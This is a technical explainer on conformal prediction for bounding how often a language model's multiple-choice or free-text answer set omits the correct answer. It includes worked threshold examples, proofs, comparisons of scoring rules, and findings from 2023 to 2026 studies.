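# Bounding how often a language model's answer set omits the correct answer, without distributional assumptions

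## Prediction sets and the risk of leaving out the correct answer

A prediction set is a set of candidate answers that a system returns for one input instead of a single answer. The set contains one candidate when one answer clearly stands out and several when none does, so its size shows how uncertain the prediction is. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods dating from the late 1990s, builds these sets so that they omit the correct answer no more often than a rate chosen by the user. Since 2023, researchers have applied it to the answers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which generate text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations.

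*Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2023) includes in its prompts a school biology question about a piece of potato in pure water. The correct answer is that water moves into the potato. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to the four options: 0.50 to water moving out, 0.35 to water moving in, 0.10 to the potato cells shrinking away from their walls, and 0.05 to dissolved substances moving in. If the system must give one answer, it picks the most probable option, which is wrong. If it instead returns every option above 0.2, it returns two, including the correct one. With a cut-off of 0.4, the set would contain only water moving out and would omit the correct answer.

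Miscoverage is the event that a prediction set contains no correct answer, or the probability of that event. Coverage is the opposite. Returning all four options every time brings miscoverage to zero, but such sets don't narrow down the answer. The practical problem is to find a cut-off that keeps the sets short and miscoverage rare, and to know how rare it is.

### What the bound requires

The user first fixes a target level, α (alpha), which is the largest miscoverage probability the user will accept, for example 0.1. For a new question X with correct answer Y and prediction set C(X), the requirement is

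$$P(Y \notin C(X)) \le \alpha.$$

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) states the same requirement in terms of coverage, the probability that the set contains the correct answer, which must be at least 1 − α.

Limiting the omission rate to α requires a calibration set of questions with known answers that played no part in building the model. For each question, the system records how strongly the model's output favoured the correct answer. It then picks a cut-off that would have kept the correct answer for all but roughly a fraction α of them. A short counting argument extends this rate to the next question, provided that it and the calibration questions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

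The condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration questions together with the new question leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The new question could equally well have appeared anywhere in the sequence. Independent draws from one fixed distribution, the usual assumption in machine learning, are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker condition. Questions drawn at random from a finite pool without replacement are exchangeable but not independent, because each draw changes what remains. Vovk (2025) gives an extreme example in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*: a random ordering of the numbers 1 to N is exchangeable but looks nothing like N independent draws, which would almost certainly contain repeats for large N. The two assumptions are essentially equivalent for infinite sequences, as Vovk explains, but differ for the finite collections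 that people have in practice.

The literature calls the resulting bound distribution-free because it holds for every distribution of questions and answers. It also holds with a finite calibration set, even if the model is poor. Such a model produces large sets, in some problems infinitely large, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note, but miscoverage stays within α.

A "distribution-free" guarantee still requires the calibration questions to be exchangeable with the questions the model is later given. Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of changing subjects with LLaMA-13B, an openly available model, at α = 0.1. When they calibrated and tested on the same subject, coverage stayed close to 90%. When they applied the cut-off from high school computer science to business ethics, coverage fell to about 83%. The theorem does not cover this case, because questions from two different subjects are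 not exchangeable. The shortfall was smaller between similar subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge, though the theorem does not guarantee this.

The bound applies to overall miscoverage, which is the probability of omitting the correct answer, averaged over all inputs. The literature calls this marginal miscoverage. Subgroup miscoverage is the same probability among inputs in a stated group, and it can differ from the overall figure. For example, if half the questions concern biology and half concern law, a system can omit the correct answer for 5% of biology questions and 15% of law questions and still meet an overall target of 10%.

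### Why a model's own confidence is not enough

Language models already provide numbers that look like error rates. A user can read the probability that the model assigns to each option, or ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. If the option probabilities were exactly right, a user could build an answer set without a calibration set by adding options from most to least probable until their total probability reached 0.9. The answer set would then omit the correct answer at most 10% of the time.

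A model's confidence scores are not exactly right, and the confidence it states can be very far off. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, a 2026 reliability audit, tested small models that answered only 16% to 29% of its ten-option questions correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above the probabilities they assigned to their answers.

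Frontier models do better, though unevenly. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit covering six laboratories, OpenAI's answers in the top confidence band had an average stated confidence of about 98 but were right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's were close to accurate on clean material and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. Across all six laboratories, 120 of the 167 wrong answers in the buried-evidence condition had a stated confidence above 80.

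Probabilities taken directly from the model can look much better on average. For LLaMA-13B, Kumar and colleagues found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of between 1% (high school biology) and 7% (marketing). For most subjects, however, the largest gap at any one confidence level was considerable. This matters because a cut-off is set at a particular level, and the model may be overconfident there even when the average gap is small.

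There has been some progress toward solving this problem with better models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and the stated confidence of two models matched their results better than the human tester's did. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Training can also help. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a problem or hand it to a stronger system. For one small model on mathematics, the quality of these decisions rose from 0.53 to 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

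Gains like these are useful, but good results on one benchmark do not provide a bound for the next batch of questions. Lin and Dong (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* that the scores of right and wrong answers overlap, and that a cut-off that works on one dataset may fail with another model, task or split of the data.

"Calibration" has two meanings here. A model is "well calibrated" if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Conformal prediction does not need a well-calibrated model. It uses the model's numbers only as scores for ranking answers by plausibility, and it uses the calibration questions to set the cutoff. Better scores give smaller sets, but the bound on miscoverage holds even when the scores are poor.

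### Miscoverage and two errors that resemble it

Researchers have built guarantees from similar parts for two other errors, and it is easy to read one guarantee as if it were another.

One of these errors is a wrong single answer. Many systems must either give one answer or decline, and the natural measure for them is the error rate among the answers they give. Lin and Dong write it as the probability that the system accepts an answer and the answer is wrong, divided by the probability that the system accepts an answer. This ratio leaves out the questions the system declines, whereas a bound on miscoverage counts every question. With a target error rate of 15% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, their method answered 46.2% of the questions, with an average error rate of 14.3% among those answers.

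Neither quantity determines the other. In the potato example, the two-candidate set contains the correct answer even though the model's top choice is wrong, so a system could have 90% coverage while its top choice is correct much less often. Adding candidates to a prediction set cannot increase its miscoverage, but a stricter rule for accepting single answers can reject correct answers as well as wrong ones, so the error rate among the accepted answers may increase. Because of this possible increase, Lin and Dong could not use the standard finite-sample theorem, and their guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows without limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) gets a finite-sample result by computing an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold and keeping the most permissive threshold whose bound meets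 the target.

The other error is including a false claim in a long answer, such as a biography or a worked solution, that contains many claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split GPT-4's output into separate claims, scored each one, and deleted the least certain. They used calibration data to decide how much to delete. An output counts as correct if the reference knowledge supports every remaining claim. For example, if a model is asked where Abraham Lincoln was born, "Kentucky" is correct, though less specific than the full answer (Sinking Spring Farm, in Hodgenville, Kentucky). The share of fully correct outputs rose from 30% to 80% on FActScore, which tests factual accuracy in longer text, and from 75% to 95% on the MATH benchmark of mathematics problems. The method kept most of the original claims. Later work, such as *Conformal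 Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), also requires the remaining claims to be coherent with one another.

Removing claims from a text makes it less likely to contain anything false, and a text with no claims left always passes. Removing candidates from a prediction set has the opposite effect, because it makes the set more likely to omit the correct answer, and an empty set always does. Mohri and Hashimoto connect the two settings mathematically by treating a text as shorthand for the set of all statements that imply it, so a vaguer text corresponds to a larger set. The settings still differ greatly for a user, because Mohri and Hashimoto's method returns one text with a bound on the chance that it contains anything false, whereas a prediction set may consist mostly of wrong answers and still count as a success if it includes one correct answer.

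### From fixed options to free text

According to Vladimir Vovk, conformal prediction grew out of discussions he had with Alexander Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik at Royal Holloway, University of London, in the summer of 1996. Vapnik was working on support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary between two classes depends on a small number of training examples, called support vectors. These machines predicted well but gave no usable measure of how much to trust each prediction.

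*Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 2013; first published in 1998) describes a method that gives a new example each possible label in turn, refits a support vector machine, and checks whether the new example becomes a support vector. If only a small fraction of all the examples are support vectors, the new one is unlikely to be among them under its true label, so a label that makes it one is suspect. The method was tested on separating handwritten 2s from 7s in US postal data. Predictions chosen to maximise confidence made 5 errors in 100, against 1 for the ordinary support vector machine. Gammerman and his colleagues therefore kept the ordinary machine's predictions and added their own measure of confidence, and conformal methods have largely kept this separation between prediction and confidence.

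This early version handled only two classes and had to refit the model for every new example. The general form followed in 1999. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version, which fits the model on one part of the data and calibrates on the rest, so it never has to refit. The split version is the practical choice for language models because retraining one for each question would cost far too much.

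Prediction sets were easy to extend to language models answering multiple-choice questions. The options always include the correct answer, so a loose enough cut-off is certain to include it, and checking an answer only requires comparing two letters. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues treated LLaMA-13B as a classifier with four classes, A to D, and built sets for questions in 16 subjects. Coverage met the 90% target in every subject, and the sets were larger in hard subjects such as formal logic than in easier ones such as marketing.

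Nobody can list and score every possible free-text answer, so the candidates have to come from sampling, which means running the model repeatedly on the same question. The method in *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) samples answers one at a time, discards those that are poor or too similar to earlier ones, and stops when a calibrated rule indicates that the set probably contains at least one acceptable answer.

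"Acceptable" needs a definition too, since a correct answer can be worded in many ways. A correctness rule (the literature calls it an admission function) determines whether a generated answer matches the reference. For reports on chest X-rays, Quach and colleagues extracted the individual findings from each generated report and compared them with those of an expert radiologist. The bound applies to miscoverage as the rule defines it, so a set counts as covering if the rule accepts a wrong answer in it.

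Sampling imposes a harder limit, because a finite number of draws may not include a correct answer, and then no threshold can help. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) criticises earlier methods for assuming that the draws always include one. In *MiRD*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) count this sampling failure separately from selection failure, in which the model produced a correct answer but the threshold removed every correct one. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) calls the limit the matchability ceiling, because a set made only of sampled answers cannot cover the correct answer more often than the samples do.

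## Setting the threshold from questions with known answers

For a multiple-choice question, the only decision is which options to keep. Split conformal prediction makes that decision with a single threshold computed from the calibration questions.

The method needs a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is larger when answer y fits the model's output for question x less well. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives the option. The user must fix the model and the score before looking at the calibration questions. With n calibration questions and a target level α, the procedure is then:

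1. Compute the score of the correct answer to each calibration question, ignoring the wrong options.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take as the threshold q̂ the score of rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new question, score every option and keep those that score no higher than q̂.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 19 calibration questions and the score is one minus the probability of the correct option. Sorted, the scores are

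0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.14, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.63, 0.71, 0.78, 0.93.

The model gave the correct option a probability of 98% on the question with the first score and 7% on the question with the last. For α = 0.1, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th score is 0.78, so the system keeps any option with a probability of at least 22%.

In the question about the piece of potato, the model gave the four options probabilities of 0.50, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05, so their scores are 0.50, 0.65, 0.90 and 0.95. Only the first two scores are below the threshold of 0.78, so the prediction set contains water moving out of the potato and water moving in. The correct answer is water moving in.

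Changing the target level α can change the set, even with the same 19 scores. With α = 0.2, the rank is 16 and the threshold is 0.63. The set then contains only the option of water moving out and omits the correct answer, which is one of the misses that a 20% target allows. With α = 0.05, the rank is 19, the threshold rises to 0.93, and the set grows to three options.

### Why the bound holds

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the correct answer to the new question. We can't compute Sₙ₊₁ in advance because we don't know which option is correct. The system keeps every option that scores q̂ or less, so the set contains the correct answer exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂. We therefore only need to find the probability that Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂.

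Assume first that no two scores are equal. Sort all n+1 scores and let R be the rank of Sₙ₊₁. Because the questions are exchangeable, R is equally likely to be any integer from 1 to n+1.

If R is at most k, then at most k−1 calibration scores are smaller than the new score. The kth smallest calibration score, which is q̂, must be larger, and the set contains the correct answer. If R is greater than k, at least k calibration scores are smaller than the new one. Then q̂ is smaller too, and the set omits the correct answer. So

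$$P(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})) = P(R \le k) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Rounding up adds less than 1 to (n+1)(1−α), which also gives an upper limit:

$$P(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})) < 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

In the example, coverage is exactly 18/20, or 90%. With 1,000 calibration questions and the same target, it lies between 90% and 90.1%. The upper limit shows that the procedure doesn't far exceed its target, whereas a system that always returned every option would have 100% coverage.

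Ties affect only the upper limit. If a random draw decides the order of equal scores, R is still uniform, and a correct answer of rank k or lower still scores no more than q̂, so the lower limit holds. But coverage can exceed the upper limit. For example, if every correct answer has the same score, the set always contains the correct answer, whatever the target.

The rank formula uses n+1 because the new question's score is ranked together with the n calibration scores. With 10 calibration questions and a 90% target, the formula gives rank 10 and coverage of 10/11, about 91%. Using the ninth score would give coverage of only 9/11, about 82%, even though nine of the ten correct calibration answers score no higher.

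For the same reason, a target of 0.1 needs at least nine calibration questions. With eight, the rank is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, and there is no ninth score. Even the largest of the eight scores would give coverage of only 8/9, about 89%. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) states the convention for this case, which is to make the threshold infinite so that the set contains every option. With nine questions, the rank is exactly 9. In general, n must be at least 1/α − 1, which is 19 for α = 0.05 and 99 for α = 0.01. Even with this minimum, the threshold can be well off the target, because the bound averages over calibration sets and a small set can be unrepresentative. Bounds that hold with confidence 1−δ for the threshold actually chosen need more data.

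The proof fails if someone tunes the score on the calibration questions, because those questions would then tend to have lower scores than a new question, and R would no longer be uniform. Mariya (2026) avoided this in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* by using a quarter of the questions to rescale the model's probabilities, another quarter to set the threshold, and the remaining half for testing.

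### The same rule as a limit on misses

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, arrive at the same threshold by counting misses. Let λ be a candidate threshold, with larger values keeping more options, and let M(λ) be the number of calibration questions whose set would omit the correct answer. Their rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

$$\frac{M(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

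The added 1 counts the new question as a miss in advance. In the example with 19 scores, M(λ) + 1 can be at most 2, so one miss is allowed. The smallest threshold with only one miss is the 18th score, 0.78, as before.

This version also covers errors other than leaving out a single correct answer. The user defines a loss for each question, a number with a known maximum, and the method keeps the expected loss at or below α. If a question has several correct answers, for example, the loss can be the share of them that the set omits. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a similar loss on images of gut polyps, using the share of polyp pixels the system failed to mark. With 1,000 calibration images and a target of 10%, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%.

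The proof compares λ̂ with λ′, the smallest threshold at which the average loss over all n+1 questions is at most α. Computing λ′ would require knowing the new question's answer. The rule for λ̂ sets the new question's loss to its maximum possible value, so λ̂ is at least as large as λ′, and the loss at λ̂ is no greater than the loss at λ′. Since λ′ depends on all n+1 questions in the same way, the new question's loss at λ′ is equally likely to be any of the n+1 losses, whose average is at most α.

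The proof needs λ′ because λ̂ depends on the calibration questions but not on the new one, so the n+1 losses at λ̂ are not interchangeable. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* uses the same rule for sampled answers, but its proof omits this step and equates the expected loss at λ̂ with the average over the n+1 questions. The two are not equal in general, but the proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues fixes the argument when their conditions hold.

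There are two main conditions, besides a technical one about continuity. The first is that the loss never rises as the set grows. Miscoverage meets this condition, but the error rate among accepted single answers does not, because it can rise under a stricter rule. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss that violates the condition, for which the rule gives an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. One fix is to replace the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any looser one. The guarantee then holds, but the result is useful only if the original loss was nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition with stability, which roughly means that adding one example to the calibration data has little effect on the loss at the chosen setting. A loss that never rises as the set grows is a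 special case, for which the rule is perfectly stable in the sense the proof needs.

The second condition is that the loss on every question is at most α at the loosest setting. This always holds when the answers are listed options, but it may fail when they are sampled, since every sampled answer can be wrong.

### One minus the probability, or the cumulative probability

The bound holds for any score fixed in advance, but the choice of score affects how large the sets are and which questions have sets that omit the correct answer. Studies of multiple-choice questions mostly use two scores.

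The score equal to one minus the option's probability is called LAC, for "least ambiguous set-valued classifiers", and comes from Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2019). If the model's probabilities are right, this score gives the smallest average set for a given coverage. Each option kept adds one to the total size of the sets and adds its probability to the expected number of correct answers covered. Keeping the most probable options, whichever questions they belong to, therefore reaches 90% coverage with the fewest options.

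Keeping the sets small means omitting the correct answer more often on hard questions, where every option has a low probability. Suppose the model gives four options probabilities of 0.31, 0.28, 0.21 and 0.20. The threshold from the worked example keeps the first two, whose probabilities add up to 0.59. Even if the model's probabilities are exactly right, this set omits the correct answer 41% of the time. On an easy question where the top option has a probability of 0.97, the set keeps only that option and omits the correct answer 3% of the time.

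Adaptive prediction sets (APS), which Romano, Sesia and Candès introduced in 2020, aim to even this out. An option's score is its probability plus the probabilities of all the more probable options. For the potato question, the scores are 0.50, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00. If the threshold is 0.90, the set includes every option whose score is at most 0.90. The hard question above has scores of 0.31, 0.59, 0.80 and 1.00, so its set now has three options instead of two.

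This basic form of APS works badly when a model is very confident. A correct top choice with a probability of 0.97 scores 0.97, which is worse than the 0.50 scored by a correct top choice with a probability of 0.50. If a model is often both correct and confident, most calibration scores are close to 1, and so is the threshold. Any question on which the model is less confident then gets nearly all the options in its set. On the questions where the model is most confident, even the top option can score above the threshold, leaving the set empty.

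*Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports results for the two scores separately. The target was 90% coverage, and each question had six options. The two scores gave different results for Qwen-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Task | Accuracy | Coverage, LAC | Set size, LAC | Coverage, APS | Set size, APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
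| Exam questions (MMLU) | 64.3% | 90.4% | 2.39 | 94.7% | 3.21 |
| Reading comprehension (CosmosQA) | 91.5% | 91.6% | 1.00 | 98.8% | 2.47 |
| Commonsense inference (HellaSwag) | 91.0% | 91.4% | 1.01 | 99.2% | 3.03 |
| Choosing a reply in a dialogue (HaluDial) | 73.9% | 90.3% | 1.54 | 93.5% | 2.33 |
| Choosing a summary (HaluSum) | 49.3% | 89.6% | 2.26 | 89.8% | 2.47 |

With 5,000 calibration questions and no ties, coverage should average between 90% and 90.02%. The reported figure is 99.2%, probably because Ye and colleagues put the most probable option into any set that would otherwise be empty. Under APS, the empty sets occur on the questions where the model is most confident, and a strong model usually gets those right. Filling the sets therefore removes most of the misses that a 90% target allows. The table fits this explanation, since the excess coverage is largest on the two tasks where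 the model is most accurate and disappears on the summaries, where it is right only half the time.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a coverage target of 80%. APS covered about 95% of the correct answers with sets averaging about 4.5 options, while the paper's own score, which accounts for rewordings of the question, covered 79.7% with sets averaging 1.63. In *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (2025), a benchmark of models that take both images and text, LAC gave the smallest sets for most models. LAC is therefore the better default for keeping sets small. APS may be worth considering for users who care more about hard questions, depending on how much of its extra coverage goes to those questions.

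### The first multiple-choice experiments

Kumar and colleagues used LAC with LLaMA-13B on subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions. For each subject, they ran the model with ten different prompts, each containing one example question, and averaged the option probabilities over the ten. They set the threshold on a random half of the subject's questions and tested it on the other half, repeating this 100 times. The smallest subjects had only about 50 calibration questions.

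At a 90% target, the sets averaged 2.4 of the four options in marketing and 3.7 in formal logic. Lowering the target to 80% reduced these averages to 1.6 and 3.2. The sets excluded little in formal logic but were informative in the easier subjects. When a set contained a single option, that option was correct far more often than the model's top choice was overall. Returning a fixed number of top options for every question worked less well, because coverage fell sharply when that number was small.

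The following year Ye and colleagues extended the test to nine open models or model families and five tasks, with 10,000 questions per task, half of them for calibration. They added two options to every question, "I don't know" and "None of the above", which were never correct. Averaged over both scores and three prompt styles, coverage for the models with 6 to 14 billion parameters was at least 89.5% on every task. Average set sizes over the five tasks ranged from 2.17 options for Qwen-14B, which answered 74% of the questions correctly, to 3.75 for Falcon-7B, which answered 25% correctly, little better than guessing among the four real options.

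Ye and colleagues also concluded that more accurate models can be less certain, citing four pairs of models in which the more accurate one had larger sets. But these set sizes are averages over LAC and APS, and three of the four pairs reverse under LAC alone. On HellaSwag, for example, Qwen-14B is 14.5 percentage points more accurate than Yi-6B and has larger sets when the two scores are averaged (2.02 options against 1.88), but smaller sets under LAC (1.01 against 1.53). In the fourth pair, InternLM-7B and Falcon-7B on summaries, the more accurate model has larger sets under both scores. The other three pairs seem to reflect how APS treats confident models, so they are weak evidence about the models' own uncertainty.

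### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies confirm that coverage stays on target and that set size depends heavily on the model. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU with 5,000 calibration questions and a 95% target. Sets averaged about 2.6 of the four options with each of three scores. With the score designed to produce single-option sets, 54% of sets had more than one option, compared with 75% and 78% for the other two.

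Mariya's November 2026 study is a good test of whether the bound holds for a badly calibrated model. It used two open models of 7 billion parameters on medical exam questions, 2,816 in English and 4,927 in Arabic. Qwen2.5-7B gave its top option a probability above 0.99 on 69% of the English questions, but was right on only 66% of those. Coverage was still within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 combinations of model, language, target level, and raw or rescaled probabilities. Rescaling cut the average gap between Qwen's confidence and its accuracy in English from 39 to 7 percentage points, but didn't change the size of the answer sets, which averaged 2.51 of four options for a 90% target.

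The weakest case was Jais-adapted-7B, a model adapted for Arabic, which answered 31% of the Arabic questions correctly. It too reached 90% coverage, but its sets contained 89% of the options on average, and two thirds of the sets contained every option. Keeping a random 90% of the options would have done about as well, so the guarantee was valid but of almost no use to a user.

The leading closed models are harder to test because both scores need the model's probabilities for the answer options. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) applied LAC and APS to medical questions with models up to GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. They had to leave OpenAI's reasoning models out of their comparison of reasoning modes because OpenAI doesn't provide those models' probabilities. For most of the models they tested, larger answer sets went with lower accuracy, and the link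 was stronger for LAC than for APS.

When a model's probabilities are unavailable, one can ask the same question many times and use the share of runs that choose each option instead. Ye and colleagues did this with 50 answers per question on MMLU. GPT-4 reached 90.4% coverage with an average of 1.65 of the six options, and GPT-3.5 reached 90.0% with 3.05. They also ran Qwen-72B both ways and got sets of similar size, with 2.43 options from sampling and 2.33 from the model's own probabilities. Yuanchang Ye (2025) also builds sets from option frequencies in *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control*, and reports that miscoverage met the chosen targets on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

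In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) sorts the sampled answers by frequency and uses the rank of the correct answer as the score. Mouzouni then fixes the threshold at rank 1, so that the set contains only the most frequent answer, and calculates the coverage, rather than fixing α and finding the threshold. The coverage is the number of calibration questions on which the most frequent answer is correct, divided by n+1. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest GPT-4.1 model, scores 66.5% on MMLU.

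Mouzouni presents this figure as a guaranteed lower bound, which is too strong because the theorem applies to an α fixed in advance, and this α comes from the calibration data. The figure is slightly too low on average, but it can be too high in any one calibration set. With 500 questions and a true rate of 90%, its standard error is about 1.3 percentage points.

GPT-4.1 is well behind the models in use in late 2026. The bound also applies to newer models, but the set sizes reported so far are a poor guide to theirs. Where newer models do well, their sets may resemble Qwen-14B's on HellaSwag. Qwen-14B was right 91% of the time, so with a 90% coverage target, LAC almost always returned a single option, which added nothing to the model's top answer. For a model that is right 97% of the time, the target error rate has to be below 0.03 before the sets are informative, and a target of 0.01 requires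 at least 99 calibration questions.

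## What the probability averages over

The rank argument shows that a prediction set omits the correct answer with probability at most α. This probability averages over both the random draw of calibration questions and the next question. A user who calibrates once has a single threshold, whose miscoverage rate on future questions can be above α. Only the average of that rate over all the calibration sets the user might have drawn must be at most α.

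The omission probability is an average over calibration sets, so the rate for a particular calibration set can exceed α. Bian and Barber (2023) describe the worst case in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*. At α = 0.1, one calibration set in ten could lead to prediction sets that always omit the correct answer, while the other nine lead to sets that never do, which still averages to 10%. Full conformal prediction, which refits the model for every candidate answer, can come close to this worst case with a contrived fitting algorithm and enough data. Split conformal prediction avoids it if the questions are independent draws from one distribution, because the coverage of its threshold then follows a known distribution.

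### The coverage of a single threshold

Suppose the scores are continuous, so that no two are equal. Let F(t) be the probability that the correct answer to a new question scores t or less. The threshold q̂ is the kth smallest calibration score, and its coverage is F(q̂). Applying F to each calibration score turns the scores into independent numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1, whatever the model or the subject. The coverage is therefore the kth smallest of n uniform random numbers, which has a Beta distribution:

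$$F(\hat q) \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

Its mean is k/(n+1), the figure that the rank argument gives, and its standard deviation is about √(α(1−α)/(n+2)). To find the chance of a bad threshold, note that the coverage is below c exactly when at least k of the n uniform numbers are below c. That is a binomial probability, which any statistics package can compute. For α = 0.1:

| Calibration questions | Rank k | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
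|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 100 | 91 | 90.1% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.001% |

So the threshold of 0.78 from the worked example with 19 scores could easily have a true miscoverage rate of 15% or more. In *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) calculate that with 30 calibration questions, coverage is below 85% for about 15% of calibration sets and below 80% for about 4%.

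More calibration data narrows the distribution of coverage but does not move its centre. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, points out that even with a large calibration set, the threshold misses its target about half the time. With 1,000 questions, the chance that coverage is below 90% is 48%, though the shortfall is usually under one percentage point. A user who can tolerate a small shortfall can use the Beta distribution to calculate how many questions are needed, as *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) does for control systems. To be 95% sure of at least 88% coverage with the ordinary rule at α = 0.1, one needs roughly 650 calibration questions.

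Ties between scores can only raise coverage relative to the Beta distribution, so they don't make a bad threshold more likely. Dependence between questions matters more. The average bound needs only exchangeability, but the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues assumes independent draws for results about a single threshold. To see why, suppose there are only 101 questions and a random 100 of them form the calibration set. Only one question is left, so the threshold's coverage is either 0 or 1, and it is 0 for 10 of the 101 possible calibration sets. The average bound holds, but the coverage does not follow the Beta distribution. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) proves that long-run coverage follows the Beta distribution if the supply of exchangeable questions is endless.

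Ramos and colleagues study calibration questions that are related to one another, for example because they come in clusters. They measure how far coverage values would have to move, on average, to turn their actual distribution into the Beta distribution. The average coverage differs from k/(n+1) by at most this distance.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that coverage measured on a finite test set varies more than the Beta distribution implies, because the test set adds its own noise. With 1,000 calibration and 1,000 test questions, the standard deviation is about 1.3 points, so a measured coverage of 88.5% does not indicate a fault. Kumar and colleagues averaged coverage over 100 splits per subject, which is a fair check of the average bound but hides this variation. With about 50 calibration and 50 test questions,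 the coverage on a single split would have a standard deviation of about 6 points.

### Bounds that hold for the threshold actually chosen

A high-confidence guarantee limits the chance of drawing a bad calibration set. The user chooses a second number, δ (delta), for example 0.05, and requires

$$P\big(\,\text{miscoverage of the chosen threshold} \le \alpha\,\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where the outer probability is over the calibration set only. The literature calls this a PAC guarantee, for "probably approximately correct". The idea goes back to the tolerance limits that statisticians developed in the 1940s.

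For multiple-choice questions, the solution is to use a higher rank, chosen from the Beta distribution. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, chooses the lowest rank for which the chance of coverage below 1 − α is at most δ. With 100 calibration questions, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is rank 96 instead of 91, so the threshold may omit the correct answer on 4 calibration questions instead of 9. Average coverage rises to 95%, and the answer sets get larger.

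Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, give a method that also handles losses other than a simple miss. For each candidate threshold, they compute an upper confidence bound on the true risk, which the risk exceeds with probability at most δ. They then choose the strictest threshold at which the bound is below α, provided it is also below α at every looser threshold.

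Checking many thresholds does not raise the probability of error above δ, because an error requires the bound to fail at one particular threshold. Let λ\* be the threshold at which the true risk is exactly α. The risk never rises as the sets grow, so any threshold whose risk exceeds α is stricter than λ\*. The procedure can choose such a threshold only if it found a bound below α at λ\*. That bound would be below the true risk, which happens with probability at most δ.

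Two upper confidence bounds are common, and *COIN* (2025) uses both for question answering. Suppose δ = 0.05 and a threshold fixed in advance produces answer sets that omit the correct answer on 50 of 1,000 calibration questions.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to any loss between 0 and 1. It adds a margin to the observed rate that depends only on n and δ:

$$0.05+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2\times 1000}} \approx 0.05+0.039=0.089.$$

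The Clopper–Pearson bound uses the binomial distribution of the number of misses. It is the miscoverage rate at which 50 or fewer misses in 1,000 questions would have a probability of exactly 5%. This rate is about 0.063. Hoeffding's simple inequality gives a looser bound because it allows for the most variable loss possible, and misses at a rate near 5% vary much less. Bates and colleagues also give a tighter form of Hoeffding's inequality, which yields 0.069 here, but they recommend the exact binomial bound whenever the loss is either 0 or 1, as it is for miscoverage.

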